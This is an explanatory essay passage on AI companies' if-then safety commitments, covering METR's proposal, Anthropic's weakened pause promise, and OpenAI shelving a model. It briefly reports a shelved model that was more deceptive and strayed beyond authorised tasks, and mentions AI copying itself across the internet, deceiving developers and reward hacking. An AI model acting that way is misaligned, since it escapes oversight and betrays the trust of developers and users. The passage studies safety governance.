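In 2023 AI companies began to publish rules for capabilities that their models did not yet have. METR formulated the idea early that year, with advice from Christiano and others. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, describes how the rules work. A company names a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests each model for that capability. It also says in advance what protections it will need, such as reliable refusals and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model. If the protections are not ready, the company stops developing more capable models until they are.

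People could support these policies without agreeing on when dangerous AI would arrive, because sceptics lost nothing if the capability never appeared. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 16 companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Painter says the policies led companies to hire more safety and security staff, because managers saw that this work could one day delay new models. He helps companies write the policies, so he is well informed but not impartial.

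Some thresholds soon worked as planned. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. These safeguards cost money but did not require Anthropic to stop.

By then Painter had noticed several problems. Companies had mostly argued that their models were safe because the models failed certain tests, and METR was finding it hard to devise tests that models would keep failing. Few outsiders checked whether the tests were any good. One small company feared that meeting the security standard would occupy its whole staff of 30. Another problem was what a company should do if its rivals already had dangerous models. METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue in that case if stopping would make matters worse, but required it to tell the authorities that the risk was intolerable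 and call for government action.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitments in its 2023 policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In November, critics cited the change in a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A promise to pause gives little protection if it lapses when competition becomes intense, which is the situation it was written for. There is a reasonable case for the change, since one company's pause may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but that was equally true in 2023.

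On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up. According to Painter, this threshold was not in the first policies, which focused more on AI copying itself across the internet. Later policies corrected this important omission within a couple of years, but by the time a company reached the new threshold, it no longer had to pause on its own.

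OpenAI provides the best evidence that standards set in advance can have some effect on what a company does. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a product launch, although it also had a commercial reason not to release a model that deceives its users. It released a successor in November, and holding back one flawed model is much easier than ceasing to develop better ones.

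### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

The scientists at Asilomar depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce their rules by withholding money. AI companies depend instead on investors and customers, who reward each more capable model. Hardly anyone was ready to pay for a cloned child, so no large industry existed to resist the ban on human cloning. A pause in AI development would cost the leading companies a great deal while their competitors carried on.

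AI also moves much faster than embryo research did. The 14-day limit stood for decades before any laboratory could reach it, which gave Parliament time to make it law and scientists time to get used to it. Anthropic made a promise to pause and weakened it less than three years later. The European Union acted quickly by its own standards, yet nearly four years passed between ChatGPT's release and the first enforcement powers.

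Finally, AI capabilities develop gradually. The birth of Louise Brown settled whether IVF could work, and it is clear whether an embryo has reached its fifteenth day. No comparable event marks the point at which a model becomes able to deceive its developers or automate their research, so experts have to infer this from tests, and companies can dispute the results. Gradual development also lets safety researchers study reward hacking and deception in today's models before stronger ones exist, an opportunity Kass and Ramsey never had. The findings will apply to stronger models only if those models fail in the same ways.
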